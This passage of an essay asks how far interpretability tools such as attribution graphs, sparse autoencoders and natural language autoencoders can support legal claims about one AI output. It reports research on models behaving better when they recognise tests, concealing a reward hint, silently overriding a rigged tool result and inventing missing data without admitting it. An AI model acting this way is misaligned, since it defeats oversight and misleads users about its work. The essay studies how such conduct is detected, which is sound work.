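Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe Anthropic's Jacobian lens as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens estimates a direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to output that word later. It needs no labeled passages. An engineer can see which words are active at a given point and swap one for another.

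Anthropic's researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered 8 without writing "spider". When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, such swaps redirected 54 to 70 percent of the answers.

The researchers also used the lens to check probes. They split each direction that probes had found for the middle step into a part the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, yet swapping it changed 61 percent of the answers, while swapping the remainder changed 28 percent. Much of what a probe detects may therefore have little to do with what the model writes next.

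With only a probe, the expert can say that information was present, but if a swap succeeds in the disputed run, she can say that the answer depended on an intermediate step she can name. Finding nothing with the lens is weaker evidence because the lens relies on averages. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some text positions in the average add mostly noise, and their improved version, which discards many of those positions, reveals more of the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

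### Sparse autoencoder features and steering

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength at that moment. Nearly all the strengths are zero. A person or another model labels each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. In the man's transcript, the expert would see a short list of labeled features at every token, perhaps "household hints" or "old-fashioned prose". The labels can be wrong, and the dictionary may have no feature for whatever mattered to the output.

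Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of a pattern in a model's activations while the model runs. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude Haiku normally answered "How old are you?" by saying that it is an AI. When researchers tripled the strength of a single feature linked to a preschooler persona, the model said it was five years old.

The same experiments show that a feature can be active without causing the output. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" contributed to the preschooler persona's refusals to answer. But it was also active when the prompt cast the model as a graduate student, so it could not produce a refusal on its own.

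Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an experiment on 129 multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly. Giving the questions a harmful framing cut the model's accuracy from 100 percent to 48.1 percent, and suppressing a single refusal feature raised it back to 93 percent. The team asks readers to treat the result as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Still, it is the right kind of experiment for a dispute about one output. For any question the model got wrong under the harmful framing and right after the suppression, the researchers can compare the original answer with a rerun in which only that feature was changed.

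The man's expert should suppress features in the same way. If she strengthens a columnist feature and vinegar appears in the output, the developer can fairly reply that strengthening a feature enough will make a model output all sorts of things. Weakening the feature in the man's own run is the better test, though she would still have to account for sampling and for other components that compensate.

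Many steering results measure how often a model behaves in a certain way. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests fell to zero because it had become better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes this result. Nanda said in a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. This was a valuable finding about the model as a whole, but not about any particular transcript.

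Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and was disappointed. It had predicted that a classifier built from SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, and the prediction was mostly wrong. The team still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody expected, which is roughly the help the man's expert needs at the start.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output in one run, so of all these methods it comes closest to the man's question. To make one, researchers first train a large set of features that imitate the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. They substitute these features into the model for the prompt in question and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the substitute gives the same output as the original. They also hold fixed which earlier tokens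 the model draws information from. With that fixed, the effects of features on one another simply add up:

effect of feature s on feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The researchers then discard the weak links, group similar features and label what is left.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then from those and features for the idea of a capital to "Austin". But a model could also answer "Austin" because it had memorized that the two cities go together. To test whether the model used the Texas step, the researchers switched off the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt, and the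 model answered "Sacramento".

This is about as good as current evidence on a single output gets. The researchers intervened on the same prompt they wanted to explain, and they could predict the new answer beforehand. A clumsy edit might have stopped the model from saying "Austin", but it would have been unlikely to produce the capital of California by accident.

The method can also help explain errors. Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names and so affects whether the model answers a factual question or responds that it doesn't know. When this circuit misfires, the model can make up an answer. An expert who traced a false statement about a real person to such a misfire could describe a specific defect.

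Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to some tokens and not others. That would be a serious gap in a dispute about an instruction the model ignored.

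*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing on a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons in this model that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

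Goodfire trained 589,824 features, built a graph from that one prompt, and then examined the most influential features on about a hundred prompts with different starting years. It found features that promote later years and some unexpected ones, such as features that track odd and even numbers. Some features did not match the known mechanism. The highest-ranking feature for one of the likely answers promoted large years almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favor 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire could not say for certain why, but suggests that measuring a feature in isolation may hide how it works with others. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14.

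A feature that works only between 6 and 14 would be a poor explanation of how the model compares numbers, but it could still be part of a correct explanation of the answer about 1711, so this limitation is less serious for a lawsuit than it might seem. However, if an expert labels the feature "greater than", a court may take the label as a description of how the model always behaves. And because a graph describes a substitute for the model, an expert should test the graph's main claim by intervening on the original model, as the Texas experiment did.

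### Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns activations into ordinary prose. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer takes the activations at one token and writes a short description. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair together and reward the verbalizer when the rebuilt activations come close to the originals. They measure closeness by the fraction of variance explained:

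FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

Zero is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. The NLAs they evaluate reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The idea is that a description must carry real information about the activations if another network can rebuild them from it. But a description can score well without being true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which an opposing expert would probably raise early. The descriptions also contain invented details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighboring tokens and check them by other means.

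One such check is to edit the description. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled.

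Another experiment answers the objection that an edit full of mice just makes the model more likely to write "mouse". The researchers asked for a random odd number, but a line in the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers far more often. The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so the description had evidently captured something that came before the choice. However, small changes to the prompt altered the result, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through the public version of the model, so a claimant with an ordinary account would have had no way to confirm it.

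In the paper's closest example to a forensic report, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct result was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's text, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

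The NLA's text also referred to deception, which a lawyer would cite as evidence of intent. But the references appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer, not before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them as the model registering a mismatch rather than planning to deceive. That reading is sensible, but it rests on the timing of a few words in a generated description, and only one method supports it, compared with two for the claim about where 491 came from.

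It is even harder to show what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when its written reasoning didn't mention a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token mentioned testing. They flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate rose when they steered the model toward the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it.

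Those experiments make it likely that the NLA picks up something real, but they don't calibrate it. The researchers write that nobody can observe the model's true belief, and recommend using the figures only for comparison. On one evaluation, where the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, the NLA detected less suspicion than the text itself contained. It detected none even on tokens right next to the written suspicion. So an NLA's failure to detect something is poor evidence that it is absent.

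The researchers also consider it impractical to run an NLA on a whole transcript of more than roughly ten thousand tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines. Agents that work for hours can produce far longer transcripts, so the investigator has to choose which parts to examine, and the other side will want to know how she chose them.

Activation oracles, a related tool, are models trained to answer questions about activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" The man's expert could ask one whether the model had represented the danger of the gas. But the question suggests an answer, and an oracle can produce a plausible one without drawing much on the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording moved their oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction. They give more weight to an NLA's unprompted description,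 much as a court is warier of answers to leading questions. An oracle's answer is best treated as a lead until an intervention supports it.

### Tracing a behavior to its training data

Some disputes concern the training data behind an output. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how an output would change if training had given slightly more weight to one example. The calculation uses a matrix describing how the training error curves as the model's parameters change. For a large model, that matrix is far too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. The result is also an estimate of the effect of a small change in an example's weight, whereas a court's but-for test concerns the effect of leaving the example out.

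Anthropic researchers traced one strange behavior in Claude Opus 4.6 by a more ordinary method. They worked out what kind of mistake in the data would explain the behavior, then looked for that mistake.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one conversation, an English-speaking user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", which suggested that the word was not the cause. When the researchers replaced it with "champagne" and ran the prompt again, the model still replied in Russian, so this reply did not depend on the word.

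They then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively, and counted the languages named in the NLA's descriptions. The descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote any of it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero, so the NLA was not just mentioning foreign languages from time to time.

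According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as "really" a native speaker of some other language, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers reasoned that a model could learn this from fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English but accidentally left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such data would learn that some English prompts call for a Russian answer and would look for signs of which ones. When the researchers searched the training data, they found examples that matched this description.

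The case is strong because its last step didn't depend on the NLA. The researchers had described a particular defect in a set of files, and that could be checked by looking at the files. NLA descriptions can include invented details, but that wouldn't explain malformed examples in the training set. No comparable check exists for whether the model suspected a test.

The researchers do not report retraining the model without the malformed examples, so the data's role is a very good inference that nobody has confirmed by intervention. It also explains why the model had the habit, not why it gave one particular reply. Anthropic could go further by repeating the fine-tuning stage without those examples and sending the same prompt many times. This would cost much less than retraining the whole model. Suppose the share of Russian replies fell from 40 percent to 1 percent. On the assumptions used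 for the luggage case, the probability that the malformed data was necessary for a given Russian reply would be (0.40 − 0.01) / 0.40, or about 0.98.

In a second case from the same paper, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, while its working repeatedly gave 24. The team already suspected that the model had memorized math problems with incorrect answers, and the NLA helped trace the behavior to the training data. In a separate test, AI agents with an NLA identified the cause of a planted fault without seeing the training data.

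An outsider could not have carried out the Russian investigation, because it required the model's activations to identify the likely defect and the training files to confirm it. Anthropic had both. The team has released NLAs for some open models, which helps researchers but doesn't give outsiders access to a closed model's files. A claimant who correctly guessed that bad data was responsible would still have had no evidence to present in court.

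### Where the field stands

The two best-known industry teams have both moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, when Nanda and colleagues wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach", though they did not rule it out. They said they would choose problems whose solution they could measure. They also wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models in complex environments, agentic behavior and long chains of thought. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes this passage in discussing why investigators of a serious AI incident that summer apparently never looked at the model's internals.

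Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic on December 3, 2026. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. Lindsey gives two reasons that bear directly on the burden of proof. The first is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is making transcripts less informative. The second is that, after several incidents, developers increasingly have to investigate what went wrong and explain it in public. Lindsey writes that those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Interpretability tools support claims of that kind least well, particularly when the model's run is long.

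*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, presents the most optimistic view. Many researchers had concluded that a single neuron often does several unrelated jobs because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. That belief motivated SAEs, which are meant to separate those concepts. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence and that a neuron's jobs usually turn out to be related. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

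In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations. About 90 percent of these had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

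Two papers from November 2026 support parts of it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion piece from Goodfire, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of a newer Qwen model increased its average prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish between random text and a passage in which the neuron fired with 95 percent accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

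Responses have been mixed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the findings apply to closed models, but expects that at least some findings do.

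Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent contradict each other less than they seem to, because someone can name almost every part of an engine without knowing why it stalled. If Cammarata is right, the man's expert would benefit a good deal, because she could study the model's own neurons instead of defending a substitute for them. But she would still have to show what those neurons did in one run, which she couldn't learn from an average such as the 2.9 percent increase in error. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved tend to be readable. An expert who tested neurons one at a time could therefore label every one correctly and find that none passed the but-for test.

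### What an expert could claim about one output

The grades below assume the expert has the weights, the exact prompt and the settings. "Supportable now" means an existing method, properly checked, is enough to support the claim. "With corroboration" means the claim needs a second line of evidence that doesn't rely on the first. A court could reasonably set different thresholds. A claim about a short answer would drop at least one grade if the model had produced the answer at the end of a long run.

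| Grade | Claim about one output | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Supportable now | The reply did not depend on a particular word in the prompt. | Replace the word and rerun many times, as with "vodka" and "champagne". |
| Supportable now | Activations at this token resembled those for a named topic. | A probe that works on passages held back from its training. This doesn't show that the model used the information. |
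| Supportable now, when the method works on the prompt | A short answer depended on a particular middle step, such as Texas. | A swap in the same run that produces the predicted new answer. |
| With corroboration | The model used a figure it had already worked out instead of the tool's result. | Agreement between an NLA and an attribution graph, preferably with an intervention as well. |
| With corroboration | A particular feature led the model to refuse or to answer wrongly. | Suppression in the disputed run, plus a check for components that compensate. |
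| With corroboration | A defect in the training data gave the model the habit behind this reply. | Finding the data. Repeating the fine-tuning without it would make the claim much stronger. |
| With corroboration, and only as a comparison | The model represented its situation as a test but did not write this down. | Repeated NLA readings that change as expected when the situation becomes more or less realistic. |
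| Not supportable | Nothing else inside the model contributed to the output. | A far more complete account of the model than any current method gives. |
| Not supportable | The model took a step in a long agentic run because of a particular motive. | A way to check the motive independently, and tools that can cover the whole run. |
| Not supportable | The model held a particular belief, with a particular strength, throughout a long agentic run. | A calibrated measure of belief, which NLAs do not provide. |

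## Errors in interpretability findings and the reliability courts require

The man's expert could use any of these methods competently and still give the court a false explanation of the bleach answer. She may have found a pattern that would appear in any network, or picked one of many explanations that fit equally well. If she used a tool that generates written explanations, its output may include fabricated details. A U.S. judge must decide whether her method is reliable enough before a jury can hear her testimony.

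### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because it tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research, where a method produces an explanation of a network whose weights are random.

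The problem affects most families of methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, can look just as plausible when the network's weights are randomized. Probes can recover information from randomized networks with high accuracy, and SAEs find features in them that look interpretable. Methods that intervene on a network are also affected. One study proved that existing techniques for matching a network to an algorithm can, in general, find a match in a random network.

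The error in the salmon study, false alarms from running many tests, is fairly easy to fix. Suppose the man's expert suppresses 1,000 features one at a time, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. She should expect about 50 features to look important even if none of them is. She can set a stricter threshold, or choose a feature using one set of runs and test it on new ones.

Allowing for chance doesn't help when a random network really does contain the pattern. For those cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same method on many randomized copies of the network and counting how often a copy scores at least as well as the real one:

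p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

B is the number of copies. A small p means a network that had learned nothing would seldom produce such a result. With 20 copies, p can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If the expert wanted to test all 1,000 features this way, with a threshold 1,000 times stricter, she would need about 20,000 copies, far more than if she committed to one hypothesis first.

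The paper tries this on probes that detect whether a film review is positive, using an early language model called BERT. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomized copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the numbers that represent each word, and random layers preserve it. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places, run on another model, did pass the test, with the final layers of the trained model clearly beating the randomized ones.

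A probe for poisonous gas could therefore give the man's transcript a high score just because the word "bleach" appears in it, so a high score would be poor evidence that the model had worked out the danger.

The paper recommends choosing a comparison that fits the claim, such as a partially trained version of the model. A fully random network won't work for every claim about his answer, since it would write gibberish. For an intervention, the natural comparison is a random change of the same size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in their odd-number experiment, where steering from "reward" to "penalty" produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. If the expert suppresses the columnist feature and the vinegar disappears, she should also show that the vinegar usually remains after equally strong changes to other features.

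### Many explanations for one behavior

A finding can pass all of these tests and still be only one of many explanations that fit the evidence. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can single out one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible explanation instead of stopping at the first good one.

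The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that gave every correct answer when run alone, and found 85. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in a way that agreed with the neurons' activations. On average, each circuit allowed 535.8 such readings.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved exactly like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In total, the small network had more than 45,000 explanations that met the field's own criteria, and most were incompatible with one another.

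As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. These are undercounts because the search skipped the denser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for large models, since they learn a wide variety of tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a modern language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

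How much this matters to a court depends on whether the competing explanations differ on the facts in dispute. If they all predict that the model would have recommended water without the columnist persona, the judge can accept that prediction without choosing between them. If one predicts that it would still have recommended vinegar, someone has to run an experiment to distinguish between them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of an OR gate, where either of two components can switch the output on by itself. An explanation that mentions only one component, whichever it is, reproduces every output. The two single-component explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. Forcing each component on in turn while the input is off shows that a correct explanation must include both. In a large model, it is hard to know which experiments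 would distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations until someone has run those experiments.

The paper also distinguishes the effect of an intervention from the conclusion people draw from it. If the expert specifies exactly what she changed and in which run, the effect has one correct value. But that effect doesn't show that the behavior comes from the component she changed, because other components may also have been sufficient to produce it. Testimony that vinegar appeared in 20 of 500 runs before she suppressed a feature and in 1 of 500 afterward is much easier to defend than testimony that she has found the source of the model's dangerous advice.

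### Faithfulness scores and the choice of test

The developer's expert might instead tell the court that her circuit is "90 percent faithful". Researchers commonly get such a score by removing everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's behavior remains. The score measures how closely the circuit's outputs match the full model's, and they can match even if the circuit doesn't match the model's computation.

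*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers remove the rest of the model. The luggage case shows how this could happen. The full model's logit difference in favor of "deny" was 2.0. Suppose an engineer keeps a proposed circuit and replaces everything else with average activations from many insurance files. The logit difference is 1.8, so she reports 90 percent. If she instead uses activations from the file with no earlier claim, the difference is only 0.8, or 40 percent, because the replaced parts now push toward "approve" and offset some of the circuit's effect.

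Both figures are correct. As Miller and colleagues put it, the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. An expert who tried both and reported only the first would mislead the court without stating anything false. She could avoid this by choosing the test before seeing any results, or by reporting every version she ran.

### Descriptions that contain inventions

Tools that write prose introduce another kind of error, because a description can get the topic right and the details wrong. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example in which a natural language autoencoder described activations from a passage about a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The description correctly mentioned an event promoting Korean but placed it at Loyola in Chicago and added a student group from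 UC Berkeley.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims about the text "at a substantial rate". Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. These patterns are useful guides, but the researchers could check only claims about the text, which anyone can read. A lawsuit is more likely to depend on a claim about what the model was doing, which can't be checked against the text.

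It isn't clear that more training reduces false claims. In the Anthropic team's experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased under the standard method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behavior. A tool's usefulness is therefore a poor guide to whether any one sentence it produces is true. Chen proposes a different training method that slows the increase.

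This is partly because, in training, an NLA's description only has to identify the activations well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a sentence can identify an internal state without saying what that state does, much as a license plate number identifies a car without describing its engine.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether reconstruction scores can distinguish true descriptions of activations from false ones. For each of 40 conversations, the researchers compared the score of the true description with the scores of eight others. When the others described different activations, the true one scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true description with one, two or four claims made false, it scored higher only 56 to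 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Changing one token of a description moved the rebuilt activations by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstructor already missed the originals by 22 degrees. A change from "noticed" to "concealed" could decide a case, and this kind of check would probably miss it.

Training can reduce invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they applied the penalty throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

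The researchers also measured something close to a forensic error rate. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. Another model then read the NLA's descriptions for signs that the information was invented. It wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the transcripts with no invention. However, the results varied so much between NLAs trained the same way from different random starts that the researchers didn't use the test to compare designs. A court would therefore need the error rate for the particular NLA the expert used.

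There is less evidence on activation oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports an improved oracle that hallucinates less than the original. It also warns that an oracle can do well in tests by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports an informal experiment on a model's description of the film *Her*, which got three of 14 details wrong. An oracle asked about the description flagged three statements, two of which were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. The experiment used only one example, and it tested whether an oracle can spot a model's mistakes, not how often the oracle itself makes things up.

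### What Rule 702 asks of an expert

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge in a U.S. federal court decides whether expert testimony is reliable enough to be heard. The side offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert applied reliably to the case. According to a report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, many courts had been treating these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. A 2023 amendment therefore wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule.

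Whoever offers evidence must show that it is reliable, regardless of which side bears the burden of proof. If a legislature required developers to disprove a defect, a developer that relied on an attribution graph would still have to show that the graph was reliable. If it could not, the judge could exclude the graph, and the developer would have to disprove the defect with less evidence.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors for judges to consider: whether the method can be and has been tested, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The Court meant these as a flexible guide, so a judge can still admit testimony based on a method that fails one of them.

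Suppose the man's expert offers an attribution graph in which features for an old-fashioned columnist suppress features for a warning about toxic gas. Her strongest point is that the graph can be tested. It predicts what should happen if she weakens the columnist features, and she can try this on the original model with the man's own prompt. Until she does, the graph is only a hypothesis about the model.

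She has no good answer on the error rate. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but the judge needs to know how often a satisfying graph is wrong. Suppose that, in cases with known answers, experts using graphs named a defect in 80 percent of the cases that had one and in 10 percent of the cases that didn't. A judge who began by thinking a defect as likely as not could then reason as follows:

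probability of a defect = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

If the false-alarm rate were 60 percent, the same finding would raise the probability only to 0.57. If the judge had initially thought a defect only 10 percent likely, even the more accurate method would leave the probability at 0.47, which is too low for an ordinary civil claim. Without a measured false-alarm rate, nobody can do this calculation for a real graph.

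Standards are also weak enough that two competent experts could train different sets of features, discard different links and label the remaining features differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state exactly what they are explaining, report their uncertainty, test against explicit alternatives and list the explanations they haven't ruled out. That would make a sensible protocol for expert witnesses, but it is still a proposal.

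The expert does better on publication, a factor meant to give other scientists a chance to find flaws. Anthropic described the method in detail, and Goodfire tried to reproduce a known mechanism with it and published the mismatches.

Whether researchers would accept an attribution graph as evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support. Researchers use these graphs to form hypotheses and to check other interpretability methods. The Anthropic team, for example, used them to check an NLA's suggestion that a model had ignored a tool's result. Far fewer researchers would accept a graph by itself as proof of what caused an output.

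A judge could reasonably exclude the graph alone. It has a much better chance of being admitted if the expert follows it with an intervention in the disputed run, because her testimony would then rest mainly on an experiment that the other side can repeat. The experiment consists of counting answers, so she can also give a margin of error. That margin would cover only sampling error, so she would still have to account for compensating components and show that her change had no unintended effects.

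### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when a testifying expert relies on an AI tool, but it doesn't clearly apply when someone offers the tool's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would require output offered this way to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements.

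The proposal has stalled. It was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to recommend action for now, revised the text and planned to study it further at its next meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

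An earlier text of proposed Rule 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered "machine-generated evidence" but exempted basic scientific instruments. The committee's revision covers only artificial intelligence, defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

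The revised rule would probably apply to an NLA's description if a technician printed it and read it to the jury. A lawyer could argue that describing activations is neither a prediction nor a decision, but a court would have little reason to read the definition so narrowly. The rule wouldn't affect the man's expert, because Rule 702 already governs her testimony. It probably wouldn't cover the chatbot's original answer either, because he offers that answer to show what the model wrote, not as an expert opinion about cleaning tiles.

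The committee's draft note lists "lack of interpretability of the machine's process" among its concerns about AI evidence. Researchers built NLAs to address this problem, but an NLA is itself a pair of language models, so the opposing lawyer could raise the same objection to it.

In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. A developer's employee with no training in interpretability might similarly try to testify that, according to an NLA, the model was only following the user's style. The other side would have to look for another ground to object.

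### Error rates and a benchmark with known answers

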